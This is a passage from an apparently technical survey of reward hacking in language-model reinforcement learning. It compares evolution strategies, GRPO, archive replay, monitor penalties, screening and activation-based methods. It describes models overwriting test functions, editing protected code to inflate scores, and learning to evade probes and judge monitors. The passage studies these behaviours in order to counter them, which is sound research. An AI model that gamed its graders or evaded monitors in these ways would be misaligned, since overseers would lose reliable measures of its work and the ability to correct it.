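The second explanation suggests which exploits ES might resist. Suppose a fragile exploit earns 1 in only 10% of the noisy copies, and the rest earn 0.2. The average is 0.28, so ES would favor an honest model that reliably earns 0.6. If another exploit earns 1 in 95% of the copies and the rest earn nothing, the average is 0.95, and ES would favor it over the honest model. Overwriting `run_tests()` could easily be this robust, because many different versions of the function work. Choosing the most probable token might delay the discovery of such an exploit, but once some copies use it, its higher reward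 would lead ES to reinforce it, as it would in GRPO.

### Coverage and weight changes

Later comparisons measured how many problems the models can solve and how far their weights move. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared ES and GRPO at equal compute in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained the first three models in the table on grade-school mathematics and tested them on six varied benchmarks. They trained the last model on harder problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks.

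| Model | pass@1, original | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, ES | pass@32, original | pass@32, GRPO | pass@32, ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

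GRPO was better with one attempt and ES with 32, although most differences were small. For Qwen2.5-7B, ES slightly lowered accuracy with one attempt.

Ba and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the population. If one model solves a problem 80% of the time and another solves it 20% of the time, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them solves it when each tries once, compared with 75% for two attempts by a model with a 50% success rate. But ES keeps only one model at the end, so the benefit has to remain after the averaging. Ba and colleagues prove that it can under certain conditions, but not that it always does.

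Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, ES typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and outperformed it with more. For the largest models, they compared ES with publicly available models that other groups had trained, so differences in training setup may explain part of the gap. Several of these researchers, including Qiu, also wrote *Evolution Strategies at Scale*.

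Broader coverage could help keep honest solutions available, but these benchmarks counted correct answers to ordinary problems. None of the comparisons measured whether the models learned to exploit a flawed grader.

Qiu and colleagues also took the low KL divergence of ES as a sign that it preserved the model's earlier behavior. The size of the weight changes complicates that claim. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence and found that ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Ba and colleagues measured a factor of 41 to 44 in their own models.

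Most of this movement is random. If rewards carried no information, each ES update would still add noise with a variance of α²/N to every weight. Over T updates and d weights, the expected distance would be

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert \approx \alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}}$$

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 with about 4 billion weights. The formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 updates and 173.2 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. The distance is therefore almost no guide to what the model has learned, whether honest or not.

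Random movement can still affect other abilities. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on a test of instruction following rose by 2.2 percentage points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. Training on one task with ES also changed the model's answers on the other tasks more than training with GRPO did, although this varied widely between runs. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the KL advantage reported by Qiu and colleagues is not universal.

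Ba and colleagues saw less forgetting after training on a single dataset. Much of the weight movement in their models had little effect on the target task, since resetting most of the small weight changes to zero left accuracy nearly unchanged. These results are compatible with those of Hoy and colleagues, because damage may accumulate over several tasks or depend on the settings. A designer worried about exploits still needs to check behavior separately when using ES, because a small KL divergence on the training task doesn't guarantee that the model behaves as before on other tasks.

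## Storing solutions in an archive and replaying them

The techniques so far work on answers that some model has just sampled. If the policy's chance of producing an honest solution has fallen to 0.01%, a group of 16 contains one about 0.16% of the time. Neither a diversity reward nor a separate baseline can reinforce an answer that isn't in the group. A strategy prompt or a frozen explorer can supply new honest attempts only while some model still produces them. An archive stores solutions outside the policy, so it is the only technique here that can bring back a solution that no model samples any more.

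### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's method of rewarding unusual behavior, uses its archive as a record of where the search has been. Each generation, the algorithm runs every candidate, measures its behavior and computes a novelty score:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here μ₁ to μ_k are the k nearest neighbors of candidate x in the current population and the archive. If the three nearest neighbors are at distances of 2, 3 and 7, the score is 4. Candidates that score above a threshold enter the archive, and the most novel ones become parents.

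The novelty score ignores the proxy reward, so a misleading reward can't misdirect the search. In a maze whose dead ends lead close to the goal, novelty search found the way out in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in three. But when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs, since robots could always reach somewhere new outside the maze. Exploits are similarly unlimited, because there are endless test functions that raise no error. The archive also makes it harder to recover a lost honest solution, because if the solution reappears, its stored copy counts as a near neighbor and lowers its novelty score.

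MAP-Elites stores solutions in order to build on them. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the basic version:

1. Choose a few features and divide the range of each into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell.
2. Generate random solutions, measure their performance and features, and keep the best one in each cell.
3. Pick a stored solution at random and make a modified copy.
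4. Measure the copy. Store it if its cell is empty or if it performs better than the occupant, which the algorithm then discards.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

A high-scoring exploit can't replace an honest solution in a different cell. Within a cell, an honest program that passes 60% of the tests loses to an exploit that passes all of them. If the reward is only pass or fail, an honest solution that passes and is stored first stays in the cell, because an exploit can only tie its score.

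Finer cells separate more kinds of solution but are harder to fill. With ten intervals per feature, three features give 1,000 cells and six give a million. Hedayatian and colleagues cite this growth as a reason to avoid archives for large models.

Keeping the best score also preserves measurement errors. *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) describes how noisy evaluations fill an archive with "lucky" solutions that once scored too high. One remedy is to evaluate each solution several times and average the scores. Averaging would not remove an exploit such as overwriting `run_tests()`, because it passes every time.

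### How ELITEREPLAY builds its archive

ELITEREPLAY, the method whose strategy categories came up earlier, combines a MAP-Elites archive with GRPO. Moussa and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions into database queries, using 5,000 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Before training, they built a separate archive for each of 1,000 of these questions, using the frozen base model to generate every candidate.

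- **Seeds.** The base model writes eight queries per question. A query counts as verified if it runs and returns the same result as a reference query.
- **Descriptor.** A second model, the labeler, reads up to 1,000 verified seeds and lists possible approaches, including some that the seeds don't contain. The list had 24 entries, such as "existence check" and "conditional aggregation". A cell combines one of these labels with structural features such as joins and subqueries.
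- **Target selection.** The labeler names up to eight approaches that could work for the question. The search prefers approaches missing from that question's archive, then those it has tried least often, then those that are rare across all questions.
- **Variation.** The base model receives the question, the target approach and a stored solution, preferably one with a different approach, and writes a new query.
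- **Insertion.** A verified query goes into the cell of the approach it actually uses. It fills an empty cell or replaces a longer occupant.

The search ran for eight rounds of eight attempts per question.

| Stage | New candidates | New cells filled | New cells per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 8,000 | 1,132 | 142 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 16,000 | 612 | 38 |
| Rounds 3 and 4 | 16,000 | 381 | 24 |
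| Rounds 5 to 8 | 32,000 | 583 | 18 |

The yield fell steeply after the seeds. Of 72,000 candidates, 38,139 passed verification, and the archive ended with 2,708 occupied cells. Moussa and colleagues selected 1,500 of the stored solutions, covering 780 questions, for replay. Training used 102,400 rollouts (100 steps of 128 questions with eight rollouts each), so the search added about 70% more generations, plus the labeler's queries.

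### Replay during training

At every step, the program also draws a batch E of 128 stored solutions, spread evenly over questions and cells, and computes a replay loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

Here |y| is the length of solution y in tokens. Minimizing the replay loss makes the stored solutions more likely, as in supervised fine-tuning. The mixing weight μ is 0.05, and the archive stays fixed throughout training.

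On new BIRD questions, ELITEREPLAY produced an average of 9.1 distinct correct strategies in 128 samples. The best competing method, MaxRL, which gives hard questions more weight, produced 6.2, and plain GRPO produced 3.0. For this count, Moussa and colleagues used the query structure described earlier, not the labeler's categories. ELITEREPLAY also kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies after training, compared with 34 to 39% for GRPO and three methods designed to preserve diversity or coverage.

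ELITEREPLAY had a mixed effect on accuracy. Its pass@1 was 52.5%, near the bottom of the trained models' range of 52 to 56%, compared with 25.3% for the base model. Its pass@128 was the highest at 74.8%, compared with 73.7% for MaxRL, 73.6% for the base model and 67.9% for GRPO. On Spider, a second benchmark with different databases, it had the highest pass@1 (78.6%, against at most 76.2% for the others) and the highest pass@128 (93.2%, against at most 86.9%). The 1,500 stored solutions therefore affected answers to questions that were never in the archive, presumably through the shared weights.

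Two variants separate the contributions of the search and the replay.

| Variant | pass@1 | pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITEREPLAY | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Replay of randomly sampled solutions | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the archive first, then GRPO alone | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

Replaying an archive of verified random samples, built with the same 72,000 attempts, gave more variety than MaxRL, so most of the gain over GRPO came from replay and a smaller part from the search. Fine-tuning on the archive before training did not preserve variety, because GRPO then removed it. Protecting honest solutions would likewise probably require replaying them for as long as the exploit earns reward.

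### A stored solution in a group of exploits

Moussa and colleagues did not test a grader with a known exploit. How well an archive would work with such a grader depends first on how the update uses the archived solutions.

One option is to put a stored solution into the GRPO group. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with LUFFY, which combines seven of the policy's own rollouts with one solution from a stronger model. If the seven rollouts fail and the stored solution passes, the stored solution gets an advantage of +0.875 (LUFFY doesn't divide by σ). If all eight pass, it gets zero. That is sensible with a sound grader, because the policy can already solve the problem. But if the seven rollouts pass by overwriting the tests, the honest stored solution also scores 1, and its advantage is again zero.

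With fitness sharing, however, the stored solution would be alone in its niche and get an advantage of +0.75, while each exploit would get −0.11, as in the seven-to-one group described earlier. Sharing works only if the group contains an honest success, and the archive would supply one when the policy no longer does.

Even with a positive advantage, LUFFY's update is weakest for text that the policy has become unlikely to produce. It weights each token of the stored solution by the policy's current probability of that token, so a token with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.01. Yan and colleagues noticed that the model mostly learned tokens that were already likely, and they added a correction that raises this weight to about 0.08. The replay loss in ELITEREPLAY gives every token a weight of 1 before averaging, however unlikely the token is, and doesn't use rewards. It therefore still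 trains the policy when every response in a group is an exploit and the GRPO term is zero.

### How much replay would be enough

In mixed groups, the GRPO term still favors the exploit, and the replay loss has to compete with it. Suppose a simple policy chooses between honest attempts and an exploit, the archive is entirely honest, and replay covers every prompt. Let h be the honest share and Δ the exploit's lead in pass rate. In large groups without division by σ, GRPO pushes toward the exploit with strength (1−μ)h(1−h)Δ, and replay pushes back with strength μ(1−h). The two are equal when

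$$h = \frac{\mu}{(1-\mu)\,\Delta}$$

Dividing by σ strengthens GRPO's push and multiplies this share by σ. The table uses the earlier examples' pass rates of 95% for exploits and 20% for honest attempts, so Δ is 0.75. The last column gives the accuracy Moussa and colleagues measured on BIRD with each weight.

| Replay weight μ | Honest share, without σ | Honest share, with σ | pass@1 on BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
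| 0.02 | 2.7% | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 0.05 | 7.0% | 1.7% | 52.5% |
| 0.10 | 15% | 4.0% | 51.0% |
| 0.15 | 24% | 7.2% | 50.3% |

At the default weight, replay would keep honest attempts from disappearing but would not stop the takeover. If 7% of attempts are honest, 69% of groups of 16 contain at least one honest attempt; if 1.7% are honest, 24% do. Fitness sharing or separate baselines could act on these attempts. Replay alone would need a weight of 0.27 without division by σ, or 0.43 with it, to hold the honest share at one half. Both weights are far above those that Moussa and colleagues tried.

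The calculation treats all honest attempts alike. On an archived question, the policy could memorize the stored solution, which always passes, and the exploit would then score no higher. For most training questions, no solution is stored, so the policy would have to solve the problem itself.

### How exploits get into an archive

An archive built before training should contain few exploits if the base model rarely cheats. At the 0.09% rate measured on LeetCode before training, 72,000 candidates would include about 65 exploits or attempted exploits. This is an advantage over collecting solutions during training, because once exploits make up half of all rollouts and honest attempts pass 20% of the time, 83% of the passing answers are exploits.

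But ELITEREPLAY's search could raise that low rate. At a rate of 0.09%, a random set of 1,000 seeds has a 59% chance of containing at least one exploit, which the labeler might list as an approach such as "custom test function". Nearly every question's archive would lack that approach, so the search would prioritize it and prompt the base model to use it, and the grader would accept the result. The real archive had 2.7 occupied cells per question, so adding one exploit cell to each question would make exploits 27% of the archive. Replay draws evenly from the cells, so it would train directly on the exploit.

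Much less contamination can be enough, as in Countdown-Code, where cheating examples made up 1.2% of the fine-tuning data. When Khalifa and colleagues instead removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems without cheating, more than with any other remedy they tried. This result probably carries over to replay, which uses the same kind of loss as fine-tuning, though ELITEREPLAY gives that loss a small weight and applies it throughout training.

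The cheating examples came from a stronger model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution. Hard questions may therefore be the most likely to have an exploit but no honest solution in the archive.

In searches that use language models to improve programs, selection can fill the top of the stored population with programs that share one exploit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 600 such runs. On a task that required scheduling 300 transactions, the highest-scoring program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit. Exploits can also displace valid programs. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the highest-scoring program had changed code that it was supposed to leave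 alone, and the search had already discarded the earlier valid program that the researchers eventually reported.

Even a clean base model can produce wrong answers that pass by accident. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether trained models inherit such answers from the base model or whether training amplifies them. It argues that training suppresses errors that work on few prompts and amplifies those that work on many. By that account, an archive built before training could contain no universal trick but still include many wrong answers that pass by accident, each specific to one question.

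ELITEREPLAY's verification can accept a wrong query that happens to return the right result, because it compares results on a single database. One Spider question asked for the three highest-rated TV series. One of the strategies counted as correct keeps only series with above-average ratings, then takes the top three. That works only if at least three series are above average. With ratings of 9, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 3.75 and the query returns one series. Some of the variety that Moussa and colleagues measured may therefore consist of wrong queries.

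### The biases of replayed solutions

GRPO estimates how to improve the current policy from answers sampled by that policy. A stored solution comes from a different distribution, so training on it as if it were a fresh rollout biases the update. The standard remedy is an importance correction like the one in PSRA, which here weights the solution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. Over a long answer, this ratio becomes extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely under the current policy, the ratio is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The correction removes the bias, but it also leaves the solution with almost no effect on the update. The supervised replay loss preserves the solution's influence but leaves the bias in place, so training no longer purely maximizes reward, which is partly the purpose of replay when the reward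 is flawed.

Other methods store only recent rollouts. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* that stored rollouts go stale quickly and can destabilize training. Their method discards rollouts after a fixed number of steps and prefers those with large advantages. It outperformed plain GRPO in mathematics, but both rules look harmful when an exploit is taking over the policy. The age limit would delete honest solutions soon after the policy stopped sampling them. The preference for large advantages would favor early exploits, which can be the only passing rollouts in their groups on hard problems.

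*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the instability more specifically to old rollouts with negative advantages. GRPO can make large updates to the later tokens of such a rollout even when the current policy would hardly ever write its opening. An archive that replays only successes avoids this problem.

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce PrefixRL, which appends the opening of a stored solution to the problem and lets the current policy finish it. The update covers only the tokens the policy wrote, so the policy never trains on the stored text. On hard mathematics problems, PrefixRL reached the same training reward as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, using half the compute.

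Starting from a half-finished honest program should raise the honest pass rate and so reduce the exploit's lead. But the policy could finish the program and overwrite the tests anyway, and a group in which every completion passes still gives no signal. Setlur and colleagues also found that a policy trained with PrefixRL learns to abandon a poor strategy even when the opening uses it. If the grader is flawed, the replacement could be the exploit.

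A fixed archive also becomes outdated as the policy improves. ELITEREPLAY's archive holds only solutions found by the untrained model, which answered a quarter of the questions correctly at the first attempt. Better solutions that the policy finds later are never added, and replay keeps pulling the policy toward the old ones. Updating the archive during training would fix this but would let in exploits once they had spread, so new entries would need stricter checks than the original ones.

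The rule that a shorter solution replaces a longer one adds another bias. Every verified solution has the same score, so length alone decides which one stays in a cell. For an easy problem, this may favor honest work. A correct `second_largest` fits in two lines, and the exploit adds a fake `run_tests()` to them. But honest solutions to hard problems are longer while the exploit stays the same length, so the rule can favor the exploit there. In database tasks, a query that returns a guessed constant passes if the guess is right, and it is shorter than almost any query that looks up the answer. Keeping the first verified solution, or choosing one at random, would remove this preference for short solutions.

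### Checking entries before replay

An archive is much easier to check than a training run. ELITEREPLAY replays 1,500 solutions, about 1.5% of the number of training rollouts, and each needs checking only once. A strong judge model, a slow test suite or even a human reader could check that many.

The easiest check is to review the list of approaches before the search begins. The labeler's list had only 24, so a person could read it in minutes and delete any that involve the grader. Developers can also test the environment itself. For the large language model *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), developers had an agent search their coding environments for exploits, closed the gaps it found, and repeated this until it found no more. This covers only the exploits the agent can find.

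Checking candidates before they enter the archive is safer than filtering the finished archive, because by then an exploit may have displaced a legitimate solution. An archive could check only the candidates that are about to fill or take over a cell, rather than all 38,139 verified candidates. Oved and colleagues likewise re-ran a program only when it would have become the new best, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a separate agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. In ELITEREPLAY, the same rule would keep suspected exploits out of the examples shown to the base model.

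A check should also use information that the candidate can't influence. Oved and colleagues caught the scheduling exploit by counting how many of the 300 transactions each program placed. On a data-transfer planning task, re-running a program reproduced its false score, because the simulator took its prices from data the program had submitted. Only a comparison with the real network exposed the exploit. Similarly, a checker for code can run each solution in a separate process with a protected copy of the tests and new inputs, and a checker for database queries can compare results on several versions of the database with different contents. The flawed top-three query would have failed on a version in which only one TV series has an above-average rating.

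## Favoring honest solutions among those that survive

Diversity techniques do not distinguish honest solutions from exploits. Fitness sharing, for example, protects small niches whether they contain honest solutions or exploits, and islands, archives and separate baselines have the same limitation. These techniques can keep both kinds of solution available, but choosing between them requires a second source of information, such as a stricter grader, a human reader or a monitor (a classifier, probe or judge model that flags suspected exploits).

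### Exploits in evolutionary program search

Some systems combine strong diversity techniques with selection by proxy reward. In evolutionary program search, a language model edits stored programs, an evaluator scores the results, and high-scoring programs become parents more often. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and its open-source imitation OpenEvolve both use islands and a MAP-Elites archive, but exploits appear in both systems.

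*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. It describes exploits as a frequent failure pattern but doesn't give a rate. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, but a program can return something that the function misreads. In one case, a program defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Before each search, a critique agent checked the setup for known loopholes. It caught common ones, but new exploits still emerged during the searches. The mathematicians had to notice them, close the loopholes and start again.

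The cache experiments in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* used 12 islands, but an exploit still displaced a valid program. The task was to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when most of it must be discarded. At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264, a program on another island scored 95.6, about the same as a model that discards nothing. It had deleted the few characters of code that limit how much to keep, so it kept everything. Programs weren't allowed to change that code, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce the rule.

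Two earlier runs had found the same trick. After the researchers repaired the programs from those runs, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a harder test, where the full memory scored 95.7. The lasting remedy was a stricter evaluator, which counts the items a program keeps and rejects the output as invalid if the number is wrong.

### Barring flagged programs from parenthood

The earlier rule that a separate agent bars suspected exploits from becoming parents comes from Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*. The test task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. Vesper used five islands and regularly copied the top tenth of each island's programs to neighboring islands, which would also spread a high-scoring exploit.

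| Model writing the programs | Exploit check | Share flagged | Highest recorded score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | On | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Off | not measured | above 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | On | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Off | not measured | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

When the stronger model could also look up earlier attempts in a database, the flagged share rose to 16.6%. The paper concludes that more capable models need such checks more.

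The check kept absurd scores out of the results, but it did not lead to better valid programs. In runs without it, the researchers discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining program was just as good. That cutoff worked because a score of 10 billion is obviously impossible here, but it would have missed a subtler exploit. With the smaller model, the check found nothing and used part of the fixed token budget, and the best score was slightly lower. Each setting had only two runs, so small differences mean little.

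### Penalties and screening in GRPO

Screening is GRPO's close counterpart to barring a program from becoming a parent. It drops flagged rollouts from the group before the update is computed, whereas a penalty keeps them in the group and reduces their reward.

Suppose a perfect monitor flags the 12 exploits in the earlier group, where all the exploits and one of the four honest attempts pass. The table gives the advantages before division by σ. A "single" penalty equals the reward for passing, and a "double" penalty is twice that.

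| Intervention | Each exploit | Honest success | Each honest failure | Total for honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.81 | −2.25 |
| Screening | dropped | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Single penalty | −0.06 | +0.94 | −0.06 | +0.75 |
| Double penalty | −0.31 | +1.69 | +0.69 | +3.75 |

Screening affects honest attempts the same way a separate baseline does, so it doesn't directly make honesty more common. A penalty does, and a double penalty reinforces even honest attempts that fail.

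Wong and colleagues ran a preliminary comparison of penalties and screening in their LeetCode environment, with three runs per setting. With a perfect monitor, models used the exploit about 0% of the time after training with penalties and 0.9% after training with screening. Both groups solved at least as many problems as models trained without the loophole. The monitor flagged only wrong solutions that passed by overwriting the tests, not correct solutions that also overwrote them. These correct solutions became more common under screening, which may explain the remaining 0.9%.

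Imperfect monitors gave mixed results:

- A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, made by flipping 10% of the correct labels at random, left an average exploit rate of 15% when used for penalties. The exploit took over one of the three runs.
- A probe, meaning a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, was only 80% accurate during training. Penalties based on it still brought the exploit rate to 0%, but the exploit took over one run with screening.
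- A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was about 50% accurate but caught 85 to 95% of exploits. Its penalties gave some protection. With screening, the exploit took over two of three runs. Both uses of the judge clearly reduced how much the policy learned about coding.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

A short calculation helps explain why a less accurate monitor can work better. Let the monitor flag a share t of exploits and a share f of honest attempts. Exploits always pass, honest attempts pass with probability p, and the penalty is w times the reward for passing. An exploit then earns 1 − wt on average and an honest attempt earns p − wf, so honest attempts earn more when

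$$w\,(t - f) > 1 - p.$$

For the simulated monitor, t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and w = 1, so honest attempts need a pass rate above 20%. The untrained model's average pass rate on these problems was about 20%, so it is unsurprising that exploits took over in one of three runs. When exploits typically broke out, honest attempts passed about 35% of the time. Wong and colleagues calculate that an exploit at that point earned 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, including the 0.5 for any program that compiles and the 3 for passing.

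Overall accuracy does not show the difference between t and f. A monitor that catches every exploit but flags 20% of honest attempts is only about 80% accurate while exploits are rare, yet it has the same 20% threshold as the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy.

### Penalties in an all-pass group

If all eight rollouts in a group pass, a penalty restores the learning signal only when the monitor flags some of them but not others. If it flags seven exploits and does not flag the one honest solution, the honest solution gets an advantage of +2.65 after division by σ, and each exploit gets −0.38.

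The result is worse when all eight rollouts are exploits and the monitor misses one, because the missed exploit then gets the +2.65. In a group without honest solutions, a penalty can only reward escaping detection.

Even a good monitor often misses at least one exploit in a group. If it has an independent 90% chance of catching each exploit, it catches all eight only 43% of the time. Random misses have nothing in common that the policy could learn, but if the monitor always misses the same kind of exploit, training makes that kind more common.

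Screening can't restore the signal in an all-pass group. If the monitor removes seven exploits and leaves one honest solution, that solution is its own baseline and gets zero advantage. But screening also doesn't reinforce a missed exploit in such a group, because the remaining solutions all have equal rewards.

### A larger test with less favorable results

The full study by Wong and colleagues used ten runs per setting and 400 training steps instead of 200. They trained the probe on general examples from other domains and used Qwen3 235B as the judge, with a prompt that didn't mention the loophole. The exploit still took over most runs with penalties from either monitor. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training.

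The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but the real monitors had consistent weaknesses. With the probe as the monitor, the policy first moved toward exploits that the probe already misclassified. Later, its internal activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. With the judge as the monitor, exploits increasingly took forms that the judge rated less suspicious.

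The probe in the preliminary comparison was trained on examples of this exact exploit, which may be why it did better. The full study supports that explanation. A probe trained on exploits from three unmonitored runs prevented every takeover when the researchers repeated those runs, with no sign of shifted activations. It also suppressed the exploit in new runs, but the activations in those runs shifted about as much as under the general probe, so training on the exploit did not remove the pressure to evade the monitor.

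More capable judges were more reliable during training, although four judges had been about equally accurate beforehand. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Adding judges may help less than it seems, because different judges can lose accuracy on the same answers. In three runs where the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34% on the same answers.

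Weak penalties didn't stop the exploit, but when the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the reward for passing, 40% of the affected runs degenerated into wrong answers written to satisfy the monitor. Screening with a probe prevented the shift in activations, but the policy could still find exploits that the probe already missed.

Without a monitor, the exploit took over every run on hard problems but only 60% of runs on the easiest set, where it appeared about 70 steps later on average. This fits the inequality above, because easier problems raise the honest pass rate and so leave a smaller gap for the monitor to close.

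Wong and colleagues then tried a stronger combination in two other environments. They made the monitor flag more readily, used easier tasks, and screened with either a better judge or the probe. One environment gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The judge lowered the exploit rate there by 23.2 percentage points and the probe by 22.4, down to the level of models trained without the loophole. The other environment rewarded detailed biographies, which encouraged invented facts. In that environment, the judge lowered the exploit rate by 86.2 points, but the probe lowered it by only 9.

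Earlier summaries of this line of work were more optimistic. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reported that models trained with the best interventions matched those trained without a loophole. The ICML 2026 abstract by Wong and colleagues reported that improved monitors reduced exploit rates from 70–100% to 0%. It is safer to rely on the November 2026 text, which concludes that no method fully stopped the exploits without hurting performance.

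### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang use the policy's own activations in a method called Advantage Modification, which needs no labeled exploits. They wrote 80 pairs of everyday sentences in which one sentence takes an illegitimate shortcut and the other doesn't. The average difference in activations over 60 of these pairs gives a "shortcut direction", and the other 20 pairs served as a check. During training, every rollout gets a score for how far its activations point in that direction. The program converts these scores to z-scores within the group and lowers the reward of rollouts above the average:

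$$r'_i = \begin{cases} r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,S(z_i)\big) & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ r_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The researchers set α to 2. Suppose seven exploits share the same high score and one honest attempt has a low score. Each exploit then has a z-score of 0.38, and its reward falls from 3.5 to about −0.65. A failed honest attempt that compiles keeps its reward of 0.5, so it now earns more than the exploits. With α = 1, each exploit would get 1.42 and still earn more than the failed attempt. This probably explains why, in Phi-4-mini, the exploit rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

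The researchers also tested a version that subtracts a penalty of αz instead. They compared both versions with penalties from a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The table lists the exploit rate first, then the share of LeetCode problems solved when the model can't change the tests.

| Model | No intervention | Judge penalty | Subtracting version | Multiplying version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% / 1.2% | 31.6% / 8.1% | 64.8% / 4.2% | 24.9% / 12.0% |
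| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% / 1.9% | 23.6% / 4.3% | 47.8% / 3.0% | 15.1% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% / 11.5% | not tested | 47.9% / 13.2% | 18.1% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% / 14.0% | not tested | 44.0% / 16.2% | 16.0% / 24.5% |

The multiplying version did best throughout, but the models still used the exploit 15 to 25% of the time. When training had no loophole, this version barely affected Phi-4-mini's accuracy (15.0% instead of 15.2%).

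Using group averages creates a weakness once exploits fill a group, because some will always score above the average and others below it. Those just below keep their full 3.5, while those just above lose nearly all of it. The group produces an update again, but it favors exploits that look less like shortcuts. Wu and Tang found that ordinary training barely changed the shortcut direction, with or without the loophole. That doesn't show whether the direction stays reliable when the policy trains against it for longer than their 200 steps.

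### Lexicase selection

Evolutionary computation also has a selection method that uses more of the information in the tests themselves. Lexicase selection, which *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) traces to work by Spector in 2012, never adds the test results together. It picks each parent as follows:

1. Put the test cases in random order and start with all candidates.
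2. Keep only the candidates that do best on the first case.
3. Repeat this with the next case, using the remaining candidates.
4. Stop when one candidate remains. If several remain after the last case, choose one at random.

Lexicase selection puts the tests in a new random order each time it chooses a parent. A program that fails most tests can therefore still be chosen if the first test is one that only it passes. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) explains that this lets programs with different strengths coexist. According to *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (2017), selection keeps shifting toward candidates that pass rarely solved tests.

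In this example, four tests check the `second_largest` function, and only the fourth uses a list that contains its largest number twice. The table gives each program's chance of becoming a parent. In the last column, the environment adds a fifth case that checks whether the original `run_tests()` is still in place.

| Program | Tests passed | First three programs only | All four programs | All four, with the fifth case |
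|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails on duplicates | 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 0% | 45% |
| Hardcodes two answers | 1, 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
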